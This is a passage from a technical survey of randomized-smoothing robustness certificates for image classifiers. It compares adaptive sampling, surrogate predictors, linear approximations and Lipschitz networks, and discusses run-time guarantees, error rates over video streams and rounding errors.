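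In theory, the betting intervals shrink slightly more slowly than the union-bound ones because their width contains log t instead of log log t. In Voráček's experiments, however, betting usually needed fewer samples.

### How much the sequences save

Voráček compared his methods with the staged scheme on CIFAR-10, using a small WideResNet with σ = 1. He then retrained the network and repeated the comparison. The table gives the average number of samples per decision.

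| Radius r | Training run | Staged | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | first | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 0.5 | second | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | first | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 1.25 | second | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| 2.0 | first | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| 2.0 | second | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

In the first run, a decision at r = 0.5 took 0.05 seconds with betting and 0.13 seconds with the staged scheme. At the larger radii, betting took 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.23 and 0.30.

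The advantage over the staged scheme varies from a factor of 1.2 to 3.7. The figure of 531 samples is the most favourable in the table, and retraining the network quadrupled it. A few borderline images probably explain much of this variation. An image whose p_A is only 0.001 above the threshold takes about 3 million samples even under Wald's ideal test. One such image among 500 would add about 6,000 samples to the average.

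Voráček criticises the staged scheme for always giving up on hard images, but for real-time use, giving up at a known point is an advantage. Voráček also calls the scheme a heuristic, which can only refer to how it chooses the stage sizes, because its error rate is proven.

### Adaptive budgets for the radius itself

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* addresses the other task, which is to find the fewest samples an image needs for its radius to stay within a tolerance, such as 0.05, of the radius from the full 100,000 samples.

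1. Before any image arrives, the method calculates the smallest sufficient sample size for each value of p_A and stores the results in a table. The table depends only on σ, α, the full budget and the tolerance, so it works for any classifier.
2. For each image, a pilot of 1,000 copies gives a rough interval for p_A.
3. The method looks up both ends of the interval and takes the larger sample size.
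4. It draws the remaining copies and computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound from all of them, including the pilot.

Stable images get the most copies, the opposite of what a fixed-radius test would do. In one example with an average of 50,000 copies, an image with p_A = 0.51 gets 35,000 and one with p_A = 0.99 gets 65,000.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the method used an average of 26,000 copies per image for an ImageNet classifier with σ = 1. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for a fixed budget of 26,000 copies, and the largest loss on any image was 0.05 instead of 0.35. Certifying 500 images on one RTX 2080 Ti took 250 minutes instead of 962, which is still 30 seconds per image.

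This method may even do worse than a fixed budget when the target radius is moderate. At σ = 0.5, it certified 42.4% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 43.4% for a fixed budget of the same average size, because it uses fewer copies for images with a low p_A.

The published procedure is not fully rigorous because it uses the pilot votes both to choose the sample size and to compute the final bound, without correcting for the reuse. When the tolerance is set on the absolute loss, this is probably harmless, because an image with a luckily high pilot count gets more new copies, which reduce the influence of the pilot votes. In the version that limits the percentage lost, the sample size at first falls as p_A rises above one half, so lucky pilot votes can make up a larger share of the total. Computing the bound from fresh copies alone would remove the doubt but require 1,000 more network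 runs per image.

### Why two comparisons from 2026 find smaller savings

*RRISE* compares its learned substitute for sampling with two adaptive methods, each limited to 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive methods used 5,883 and 7,281 copies on average, savings of only 41% and 27%. The results on three other datasets were similar.

Both methods estimate a radius instead of deciding on one. The first closely resembles the input-specific budgets just described, although *RRISE* attributes it to Seferis and colleagues. The second is inspired by Voráček but uses no confidence sequence. It draws copies in steps of 1,000 and stops when a normal approximation predicts that more copies would change the radius by less than 1%.

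This tolerance allows only a small reduction in samples. If all votes agree, 10,000 copies certify a radius of 3.20σ at α = 0.001, and getting within 1% of that takes about 9,000. The second method also computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound after using the votes to choose when to stop, so its error rate is unproven. *RRISE* evaluates the final bounds at α = 0.25, far from the usual 0.001. None of this tests how well Voráček's method decides whether an image reaches a fixed radius.

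*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that Voráček's betting method takes 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 seconds for the standard 100,000 copies. On CIFAR-10, the times are 1.2 and 9.8 seconds. If time is proportional to the number of copies, the method used about 20,000 copies per ImageNet image and 12,000 per CIFAR-10 image, several times as many as Voráček measured.

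The paper gives this single time next to certified accuracies at five radii, from 0 to 1.0, which suggests that the method had to test more than one radius. The timings are also identical for a network trained on noisy images, which gets 56.4% of ImageNet images right, and one trained only on clean images, which gets 0.6% right. The votes of two such networks would differ greatly, so the time an adaptive method takes should differ greatly too. The 24.9 seconds are therefore only a rough guide.

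### Meeting a hard deadline

A confidence sequence has no upper limit on its running time, so a real-time system has to cap the number of samples and abstain on any image that reaches the cap. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because an abstention cannot be a false certificate. The staged scheme has a built-in cap, but it is high. An image that goes through all four stages takes 131,200 copies including the pilot, which is 31% more than the standard procedure and 27 times the average in the CIFAR-10 example.

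Adaptive sampling with a cap on the number of samples can certify fewer images than a fixed budget. The RTX 5090 can classify about 191 photographs in one 33 ms video frame. For a target of 0.5σ, and leaving aside the choice of class, a single Clopper–Pearson test at the deadline requires 152 votes out of 191. The betting test requires 159 at the deadline because it allows for stopping at any earlier moment. Finishing early has no benefit if the graphics card would otherwise be idle until the next frame.

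With a fixed deadline, it is better to spend most of α on the last test and a little on one early test. If the early test uses 40 copies and an error rate of 0.0001, 38 votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.5σ, and an image with p_A = 0.99 gets at least that many 99% of the time. Borderline images lose nothing, because the final test, with the remaining 0.0009, still passes with 152 votes out of 191. Clear images finish in about 7 ms instead of 33 ms if the card handles the smaller batch as efficiently.

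The time saved is useful if it can be used for other work, such as certifying more objects in the same frame. Suppose five road signs share the 191 copies. With equal shares, each sign gets 38 copies and needs 35 votes, or 92%. If four clear signs finish the betting test after about 28 copies each, 79 are left for the fifth, which then needs 71 votes, or 90%. The fifth sign gains little because it still has fewer than half of the frame's copies.

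Graphics cards also reduce the benefit of stopping early, because they are efficient only when they process many copies together. On the Jetson AGX Orin, running 25 copies one at a time takes 16 ms, about as long as running 100 at full throughput. A program should therefore check the result once per batch rather than after every vote.

Voráček filled batches of 100 with copies of several undecided images, so his 0.05 seconds is an average over many images processed together, not the delay for one. Mixing images keeps the hardware busy when a whole test set is waiting, but a single camera frame may contain only one object to certify. Even with mixed batches, the betting method processed about 11,000 copies a second at r = 0.5, compared with 15,000 for the staged scheme, so cutting the samples by a factor of 3.7 cut the time by a factor of only 2.6.

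### Images designed to take longest

An attacker can exploit an adaptive budget by submitting images whose p_A lies close to the threshold. Attackers can similarly use small perturbations to slow down networks that stop computing early on easy images. In the staged CIFAR-10 example, if one request in ten went through all four stages, the average load would rise by a factor of about 3.6, and a server with capacity for only the normal average would fall behind. Response times also help the attacker find images near the threshold, because the closer an image is to the threshold, the longer the answer takes.

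The smoothing theorem limits this attack when the attacker can only make small changes to someone else's image. An image with p_A = 0.99 has a true radius of 2.33σ. To lower that radius to a threshold of 0.5σ, the attacker has to move the image by at least 1.83σ, or 0.46 at σ = 0.25. The theorem doesn't protect images that start near the threshold, or a service that accepts any image a user uploads.

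If the number of samples per image is capped, a hostile image can at most use up the cap and make the classifier abstain. An operator who expects hostile input should still plan enough hardware for every image to reach the cap. The adaptive method then saves energy under normal traffic but doesn't reduce the hardware needed.

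## Can a certificate be computed without sampling at run time?

Researchers have tried to avoid classifying thousands of noisy copies by training a second network to predict the votes, estimating the effect of noise from the network's derivatives, or building networks whose scores provably change slowly as the image changes. All three approaches are much faster than sampling 100,000 copies, but only the last gives a guarantee that holds for every image, including one an attacker chose.

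### Predicting the votes with a second network

In *Accelerated Smoothing*, a second network, called a surrogate, predicts from the clean image how the votes on its noisy copies would divide among the classes. The surrogate learns from real vote counts, so the researchers first had to run ordinary sampling with 100,000 copies on the CIFAR-10 training images. The sampling took 180–190 hours, while training the surrogate took 15–70 minutes.

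At run time, the program multiplies the predicted share of votes by 100,000, treats the result as a count, and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius as usual. It still samples, though far less than usual, because it classifies 100 noisy copies of the image to predict g's class. It abstains if the surrogate's top class is different.

A certificate from the surrogate took 18–25 ms, depending on the surrogate's size, compared with 11.5 seconds for one from sampling 100,000 copies. The paper describes this as a speed-up of nearly 600 times. However, an ordinary certificate from 100 copies took 39 ms in the same tests, so the surrogate is only about twice as fast as sampling with a small budget.

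The surrogate provides larger radii. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the smallest surrogate, a 20-layer network, at the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | 100,000 copies | Surrogate | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63.2% | 58.5% | 50.8% |
| 0.50 | 43.1% | 43.1% | 30.8% |
| 0.75 | 32.4% | 33.0% | 17.5% |
| 1.00 | 23.2% | 23.0% | 12.1% |

The totals agree well, but the radii often differ for individual images. For 19–23% of test images, the surrogate gave a larger radius than sampling 100,000 real copies did, by an average of 27–37%. These figures cover σ = 0.25 and 0.50 and count only images for which both radii were above 0.25. Sampling with 100,000 copies understates the radius by only about 1% in this range, so most of the excess is not justified by the image's true p_A. The surrogate's rate of overstated radii, about one image in five, is far above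 the usual failure probability of 0.001.

The Clopper–Pearson bound offers no protection, because it corrects for random sampling error and the program has not drawn the 100,000 copies. Multiplying the predicted share by a billion instead of 100,000 would produce an even larger radius from the same prediction. *Accelerated Smoothing* acknowledges that the method lacks a mathematical basis and that the surrogate does not indicate how certain its prediction is.

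A later comparison supports the same conclusion. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that such a surrogate certified 30.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, while direct sampling certified 21.8%. If both used the same base classifier, the additional certificates probably overstate its robustness, since direct sampling with 100,000 noisy copies of each image would miss few images that qualify for a certificate.

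### Correcting the prediction

*RRISE* keeps the surrogate but subtracts a safety margin from its prediction. It finds the margin by conformal calibration, a general method for bounding a model's next error from its past ones.

1. Set aside 1,000 images that the surrogate has not been trained on. For each one, record the surrogate's top class and the probability q that it predicts for that class.
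2. Draw noisy copies of each of these images, count the votes for the surrogate's class and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound with a small error rate β.
3. Subtract the bound from q. The difference shows how far the surrogate overshot.
4. Sort the 1,000 differences and choose an offset δ that all but a share γ of them do not exceed. With γ = 0.249, δ is the 752nd smallest difference, or zero if that difference is negative.

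For a new image, the program runs the surrogate once and returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). The paper's main proposition states that

P(p_A ≥ q − δ) ≥ 1 − β − γ.

In the proof, we also draw hypothetical noisy copies of the new image. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the sorted list, so it exceeds δ with probability at most γ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is wrong with probability at most β, and adding these two probabilities gives the result. The result holds even if the surrogate picks the wrong class, because p_A is at least as large as the probability of any class.

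If q − δ is above one half and the bound holds, the surrogate and g must predict the same class, since two classes cannot both have a probability above one half. The program can therefore detect likely agreement with g without running g.

The paper also reports that its surrogates work much better than those of *Accelerated Smoothing* on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two harder sets of small images, and attributes this partly to a better training objective. Its ablations suggest that the starting weights matter more. On CIFAR-100, a surrogate trained with the new objective from random weights needs an offset of 0.73, so it can't certify anything, while one trained with the old objective from the base classifier's weights needs 0.42 and can certify some images.

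### What happens at stricter failure probabilities

On four test sets, certified accuracy at radius 0 stays within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 70.26% and 70.88%. Both methods use a total failure probability of 0.25, which is 250 times the conventional value.

An appendix repeats the calibration at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. A stricter level requires a larger offset, and because q cannot exceed 1, no image can get a radius above σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). The table gives the published offsets, with this largest possible radius in brackets.

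| Test set | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 (over 2.5σ) | 0.00 (over 2.5σ) | 0.07 (1.48σ) | 0.28 (0.58σ) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 (2.05σ) | 0.14 (1.08σ) | 0.22 (0.77σ) | 0.40 (0.25σ) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 (0.99σ) | 0.44 (0.15σ) | 0.57 (none) | 0.76 (none) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 (1.28σ) | 0.33 (0.44σ) | 0.45 (0.13σ) | 0.66 (none) |

At a failure probability of 0.01, ten times the conventional level, the method certifies nothing on the two harder test sets. On CIFAR-10 its largest possible radius is 0.25σ. Sampling only ten noisy copies of an image certifies a larger radius, 0.33σ, at the same failure probability if the classifier gives all ten the same label.

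The conventional level of 0.001 is impractical. With 1,000 calibration images, δ would have to equal the largest difference, so a single image on which the surrogate is confidently wrong would bring δ close to 1.

The appendix also gives reason to doubt the headline result. The column for certified accuracy at radius 0 has the same value at every failure probability. A certificate requires q − δ to be more than one half, but the CIFAR-100 value is still 33.91% when δ is 0.76 and q − δ can't exceed 0.24. The column is therefore probably the surrogate's ordinary accuracy. If so, the gap of 0.84 points measures how well the surrogate's labels match the smoothed classifier's, not how many images either method certifies.

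Other columns give a better estimate for CIFAR-10 at 0.01. The paper reports that 65.3% of images have a lower bound between 0.5 and 0.75. These are all the certified images, since no bound can exceed 0.60 at this level. Of these, 84.1% have the right label, so certified accuracy at radius 0 is about 55%. The average radius of the certified images is 0.05, or 0.2σ.

At 0.25 the method reproduces the radii well. On CIFAR-10, 82% of certified images have a radius above 0.175 with both the surrogate and ordinary sampling. The surrogate predicts well for most images, but a certificate depends on the few for which it is badly wrong.

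### What the calibrated certificate covers

In ordinary smoothing, α limits the error rate on each image. In *RRISE*, the failure probability β + γ limits the calibrated surrogate's average error rate over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set. The surrogate may be wrong every time on one kind of image, such as a rare class, as long as the average stays within this limit. Repeating the computation doesn't help, since the surrogate always gives the same output for the same image.

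The paper's proof supports the stated failure probability only as an average over all images, although its corollary reads as if the probability applied to each certified image. The average includes images that get no certificate, so the error rate among certified images can be higher. On CIFAR-100 at a failure probability of 0.10, only 43% of images get a positive radius. If all the errors fell on those images, 23% of the certificates would be wrong.

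An attacker doesn't have to choose images that resemble the calibration set. The surrogate is an ordinary network that runs on the image without noise, so an attacker can search for a small change that makes it produce a wrong output with high confidence. The proposition doesn't limit how often such a search succeeds. The paper mentions a milder form of this problem, in which the images seen in use gradually drift from the calibration set, and recommends monitoring or recalibration.

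Even a correct bound applies only to the smoothed classifier g, while the system's answers come from the surrogate. Suppose a photograph has a certified radius of 0.4 and an attacker alters it by 0.2. The smoothed classifier would still return the same class, but the certificate does not guarantee that the surrogate will. To benefit from the certificate, the system would have to sample noisy copies of the altered photograph, which the method is meant to avoid.

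A surrogate can still support sampling by choosing the candidate class in place of the pilot round and suggesting how many noisy copies an image needs. The certificate keeps its full guarantee if the program makes both choices before drawing any noise and then computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound from fresh copies. A bad prediction then wastes time or makes the program abstain.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

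Creating the surrogate's training data takes 10,000 runs of the base classifier per training image, or 500 million for CIFAR-10. Each later query saves 9,999 runs, so *RRISE* breaks even after about 50,000 queries, which is the number of frames a camera records in 28 minutes at 30 frames a second. The break-even point is close to the number of training images because each training image takes as many runs as one ordinary certificate. It is 60,000 queries for FashionMNIST and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

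The paper puts the break-even point on CIFAR-10 at about 210,000 and 180,000 queries against the two adaptive sampling methods. Those figures seem to come from looser settings of the methods than the main comparison uses. Dividing the training compute by the sample counts in the same table gives about 85,000 and 69,000 queries, which is more favourable to the surrogate.

For real-time use, it is fairer to compare the surrogate with a small sampling budget. Compared with certificates from 100 copies, the surrogate would need about 5 million queries to break even, or almost two days of continuous video. Producing the training data with less computation would lower that number. On CIFAR-10, vote counts from 500 copies per training image gave almost the same accuracy and radii as counts from 10,000, with a twentieth of the computation.

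### Replacing the noise with a linear approximation

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* treats the network as if it were linear around the image and calculates how the noise would change the network's scores. This method needs neither a surrogate nor a network trained on noisy images.

1. Run the network once on the clean image. Its second-to-last layer produces a list of features, and the last layer combines them into one score per class.
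2. Compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how much each feature changes when each colour value changes slightly.
3. Assume that the features change in proportion to the noise, however large it is. Gaussian noise on the image then produces Gaussian scores, centred on the scores of the clean image. Their spread comes from the Jacobian, plus a term for uncertainty about the weights in the last layer.
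4. Convert the Gaussian scores into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. This conversion is called the Laplace bridge. For K classes, with mean score μ_k and variance v_k for class k, the distribution's parameters are

 a_k = (1/v_k) · (1 − 2/K + (e^{μ_k}/K²) · Σ_j e^{−μ_j}).

5. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the top class has the highest probability, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius from the count.

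The last step still draws 100,000 samples, but each is only a short list of numbers and doesn't require running the network.

With only two classes, a simpler calculation shows roughly what the method measures. Let m be the difference between the two scores on the clean image and s the length of its gradient, meaning how fast the difference changes in the steepest direction. Leaving aside the uncertainty about the weights and the Dirichlet step, the difference under noise has mean m and standard deviation σs. The top class therefore wins with probability Φ(m/(σs)), and the smoothing formula gives

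R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/(σs))) = m/s.

This is the distance at which the two class scores would be equal if their difference kept shrinking at the rate measured at the clean image. For a linear classifier, it is the exact distance to the decision boundary. A neural network's gradient can be much larger a short distance away, and adversarial examples exploit this.

The linear assumption is meant for small noise, but smoothing uses large noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28, half the distance between an all-black and an all-white image.

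### Does the approximation describe the smoothed classifier?

This can be checked against the paper's own results. One comparison, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, applies both direct sampling and the approximation to networks trained without noise. The table gives the certified accuracies.

| Test set | Method | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Direct sampling | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
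| CIFAR-10 | Approximation | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | Direct sampling | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Approximation | 67.0% | 62.5% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

The two methods cannot both be right about the same smoothed classifier. Direct sampling counts the votes that define g, and with 100,000 copies it certifies nearly every image whose p_A is above about 0.505. If the correct class had a majority on 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images, direct sampling would have certified almost that share, but it certified only 8.4%.

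The contradiction is even clearer at larger radii. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.977. According to the approximation, three quarters of CIFAR-10 images are classified correctly on more than 97% of their noisy copies, but direct sampling found almost no such images.

This is probably because the approximation centres the scores on those of the clean image, so its prediction is essentially the network's without noise. The 85.4% would then be close to the network's ordinary accuracy. The linear assumption does not account for how differently a network trained only on clean images behaves under noise.

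The certificate for the original image doesn't apply to an altered one, even if the method is taken to certify a different classifier, the smoothed version of the linear approximation. The smoothing theorem compares the votes of one function f on the original and altered images, but the linear approximation is different for every image. If an attacker alters the image, the program computes a new Jacobian and in effect uses a new f.

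The paper's theoretical result bounds the difference between the Gaussian scores and the Dirichlet distribution, assuming the spread of the scores is small, but it does not bound the error of treating the network as linear. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the randomness in drawing from the Dirichlet distribution, so it can be almost exact for that distribution even when the distribution is wrong.

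Training on noisy images raises the certified accuracy of direct sampling on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 63.4% at radius 0, but slightly lowers that of the approximation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* suggests that this training pushes the scores out of the range where the approximation is accurate. But a reliable estimate of p_A should rise when the network gets better at classifying noisy copies.

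The method lacks a guarantee and is still far too slow to run on each video frame. It takes 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet with A100 GPUs. On a Jetson Orin Nano, it takes 2.8 seconds with ResNet-110 and 1.2 seconds with SqueezeNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, it takes 1.4 seconds with SqueezeNet and 0.9 seconds with ShuffleNet. The paper's largest speed-up, 494 times, is for SqueezeNet on the Raspberry Pi. The Jacobian is probably one reason the method is slow, because computing it takes roughly one backward pass through the network for each feature, and ViT-B/16 has 768 features.

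Ordinary smoothing can classify many copies in the same time. On the A100s, it would classify about 7,100 copies of a CIFAR-10 image or 8,700 of an ImageNet photograph, enough to certify a radius of up to 3.1σ. On the small boards, it would classify between 200 and 3,600 copies, which would put the maximum radius between 1.8σ and 2.9σ. These certificates would have the usual failure probability of 0.001.

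### Networks with a built-in limit on change

The calculation of m/s would be safe if s were the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at one image. Some networks come with such a limit, known as a Lipschitz constant. Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an image x. The network has a Lipschitz constant of L if, for all images x and y,

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

The certificate follows in a few lines. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ, and let d be the resulting change in the list of scores, so that ‖d‖ is at most L‖δ‖. The attacker wants some other class j to overtake the top class A. The gap between their scores shrinks by d_j − d_A, which is at most √2‖d‖ (the worst case is when one score rises and the other falls by the same amount). The gap to the runner-up B is the smallest, so the answer cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

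R = (F_A(x) − F_B(x))/(√2 · L).

With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, the radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.49. The program has already computed the two highest scores to classify the image, so it needs only one subtraction and one division to find the radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of work on such networks, notes that the certificate requires a single forward pass.

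This certificate has no failure probability because nothing in the calculation is random. It also applies to the network that gives the answer, so a system that uses the network is protected directly. Every image takes the same time to certify, so deadlines are easy to plan for and an attacker has no slow cases to exploit.

Randomized smoothing relies on a similar property. By the smoothing theorem, a shift δ can lower σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖, so smoothing in effect gives any network a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1. However, estimating that score requires classifying all the noisy copies, while a Lipschitz network outputs its scores directly.

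### Keeping the constant small

*Lipschitz Thinking* points out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a Lipschitz constant, except networks that use attention, the main component of transformers. But it is difficult to determine the constant and to make the resulting certificates large enough to be useful.

The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. If each of 50 layers can at most double a distance, the network can multiply it by at most 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The bound is correct, but any radius calculated from it is practically zero. The true constant may be much smaller, but proving that for a large trained network is hard.

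Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. An ordinary training step would make a matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so the paper uses training steps that keep it orthogonal.

The design shifts parts of the image's internal representation sideways so that information can pass between neighbouring positions. These shifts replace convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks rely on. Shifting moves values without enlarging them. The activation function and the final pooling step can't increase distances either, so the whole network has a constant of 1.

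Such a network can't amplify a small difference between two images, so it has to rely on features that already differ clearly. Scaling up all the scores doesn't help, because it raises L by the same factor as the gap. This restriction has usually made Lipschitz networks less accurate than ordinary ones, particularly on ImageNet.

### Accuracy and cost compared with smoothing

Lipschitz networks have recently become much larger. Hu and colleagues trained models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. They also report the best results so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in both ordinary and certified accuracy.

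Whether a Lipschitz network is better than smoothing depends on the radius and on how many copies the deadline allows. A real-time system can't draw 100,000 copies, so the network has to beat smoothing's results at smaller budgets. With 100 copies and the best noise level, plain smoothing certifies 30.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 12.1% at 1.0. On ImageNet, the published accuracies imply about 36% at 0.5 and roughly a quarter at 1.0, where σ = 1.00 is the better noise level.

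These results are for plain Gaussian training, and better training raises them. In the comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, an ensemble of smoothed networks certified 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 39.6% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0. Each certificate took 9 to 120 seconds.

A single forward pass can take a lot of computation. If a network with a billion parameters applies all of its weights at each of 196 positions in a photograph, as a typical vision transformer does, one pass takes about 200 billion multiplications, or about as many as 50 passes of ResNet-50. With two billion parameters, one pass would take nearly as much computation as a 100-copy smoothing certificate with ResNet-50. On the RTX 5090, that pass would take roughly 8 to 17 ms at the efficiency measured for ResNet-50, so it would still fit into a 33 ms frame. The Lipschitz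 network's advantage over smoothing would then be its stronger guarantee rather than its speed.

Low-precision arithmetic also needs more care with a Lipschitz certificate than with smoothing, because the certificate assumes that the matrices are orthogonal and the scores exact. Rounding can change a score abruptly when the image changes only slightly, so a developer converting the network to 8-bit arithmetic has to bound the rounding error and subtract it from the gap between the scores.

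The greatest practical obstacle is that a developer can't add the guarantee to a classifier already in use, but has to train a new network with an unusual architecture.

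## What does a certificate issued at run time guarantee?

Researchers test certificates on clean images with known labels. A deployed system receives images that an attacker may already have altered and whose correct labels are unknown. It can still use a certificate to check whether an alteration below a chosen size has changed its answer.

### From the received image back to the original

Suppose an attacker changes an image x by an ℓ2 distance of less than ε, and the system receives the result, x′. If the system certifies x′ with a radius of at least ε, then x lies inside the certified ball, so g gives the same answer on both images. The system therefore has the answer that g would have given without the attack. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* for any certifier that never issues a false certificate. With randomized smoothing,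 it holds except with probability α.

The operator chooses ε, the largest change the system should withstand. If the certified radius is at least ε, the system accepts the classifier's answer. Otherwise it uses a fallback, such as a second sensor, a slower check or a person.

An accepted answer can still be wrong. If g mistakes the unaltered panda for a gibbon, the certificate rules out only a small alteration as the cause of the mistake.

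An attacker can also force the system to fall back. A change of size ε can lower an image's true radius by up to ε, so an image needs a true radius of about 2ε, plus a margin for sampling error, to be guaranteed to pass the check after an attack. For the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.50, 100 copies per image and ε = 0.5, the published accuracies imply that the system correctly accepts at least about 36% of unaltered images. After the worst possible attack of that size, the guaranteed share is about 28%, because only 28.6% of images have certified radii of 1.5 or more. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy on clean images is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, but their result assumes that the system always answers.

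Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe a stronger attack on the fallback. They poisoned 1% of the training data to plant a hidden trigger that made certification fail whenever it appeared in an image, which reduced the share of certified images by up to 95 percentage points. They attacked certifiers that compute bounds layer by layer, not randomized smoothing, but any system that falls back when certification fails faces the same risk. If an attacker can make certification fail at will, the fallback must be able to handle every image.

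A certificate for one video frame covers the next only if the distance between the two frames is within the certified radius. The second frame then has a radius of at least the first one's radius minus that distance. Camera frames are rarely close enough, so a system needs a new certificate for nearly every one. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of one colour level out of 255, two 224 × 224 frames of a motionless scene are about 2.2 apart, which is more than most certified radii. A system can reuse a certificate when someone submits the same file twice.

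The guarantee also applies only to the classifier's input. If a detector cuts a road sign out of a larger picture, the certificate covers small changes to the colour values in the crop, but not an attack that makes the detector miss the sign or crop a different area.

### How errors add up over a stream

A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. With α = 0.001 for each frame, the system may issue an average of up to 108 false certificates an hour. To keep the probability of even one false certificate in an hour at 0.001 or less, α has to be 0.001/108,000 per frame, or about 9.3 × 10⁻⁹. This calculation adds up the error probabilities, so it is valid even if errors on different frames are related.

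The stricter level raises the minimum number of samples from 10 to 27. The number of unanimous votes needed for any radius grows by a factor of about 2.7, because it is proportional to ln(1/α). The table shows how the stricter level changes the largest certifiable radius, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Samples n | Largest radius at α = 0.001 | Largest radius at α = 9.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.75σ | 0.01σ |
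| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.96σ |
| 191 | 1.81σ | 1.33σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.09σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.90σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.56σ |

The largest radius falls most when the budget is small, by more than a third with 100 samples but only 15% with 1,000. Tightening the requirement further takes relatively few extra samples. For the same radius, certifying five signs in every frame instead of one takes about 9% more samples, and extending the limit from an hour to a year of continuous operation takes about 50% more.

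A system can avoid the loss of radius by waiting for several frames, for example by acting only after three frames in a row are certified for the same class, each with fresh noise and α = 0.001. The probability that all three certificates are false is at most 10⁻⁹, so the probability of this happening at any point in an hour is at most about 0.0001. The largest radius with 100 samples stays at 1.50σ, and the wait adds 67 ms. The guarantee is slightly weaker, because it ensures only that at least one of the three certificates is true.

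Zargarbashi and colleagues instead limit the average rate of false approvals over many images. They use a computationally intensive certificate to calibrate a test that needs less computation, which then approves or rejects each new image. This limit, like the conformal coverage of a surrogate, is less suitable for video than for unrelated images, because one misjudged object can stay in view for hundreds of frames.

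### Why there are usually fewer errors

The actual number of false certificates is usually far below 108 an hour. When the system only checks whether the radius is at least ε, it makes an error only if an image's true radius is smaller than ε but the system concludes from the votes that it is at least ε. This is likely only when the true radius is just below ε.

For example, certifying a radius of 0.5σ with 191 copies takes at least 152 votes. An image right at the threshold, with a p_A of 0.69, gets that many slightly less than once in 1,000 attempts, and an image with a p_A of 0.60 does so less than once in 100 million. An image whose true radius exceeds 0.5σ can't be falsely certified at that radius.

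Even when a certificate overstates the radius, there may be no adversarial example within that radius, because the theorem assumes the worst possible network. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, cite attacks that Cohen and colleagues ran on their ImageNet classifier. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with changes of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53% with changes of up to twice the radius.

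A persistent attacker can raise the error rate by finding images just below the threshold and submitting them repeatedly. If each attempt uses fresh noise, about one in 1,000 may produce a false certificate, and a camera records 1,000 frames in 33 seconds. An operator who expects such attacks should set the error limit per hour or longer instead of per image.

### Rounding errors

The smoothing theorem treats colour values and noise as exact real numbers, but computers store them with a limited number of digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this difference can lead to badly wrong certificates.

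Their simplest example is an "image" with a single colour value, x. The base classifier computes (x − a) + a, where a is 210/255 (about 0.82), and returns class 1 if the result equals x exactly. In exact arithmetic the result always equals x, but a computer rounds after each step, so the result can differ from x in the last digit.

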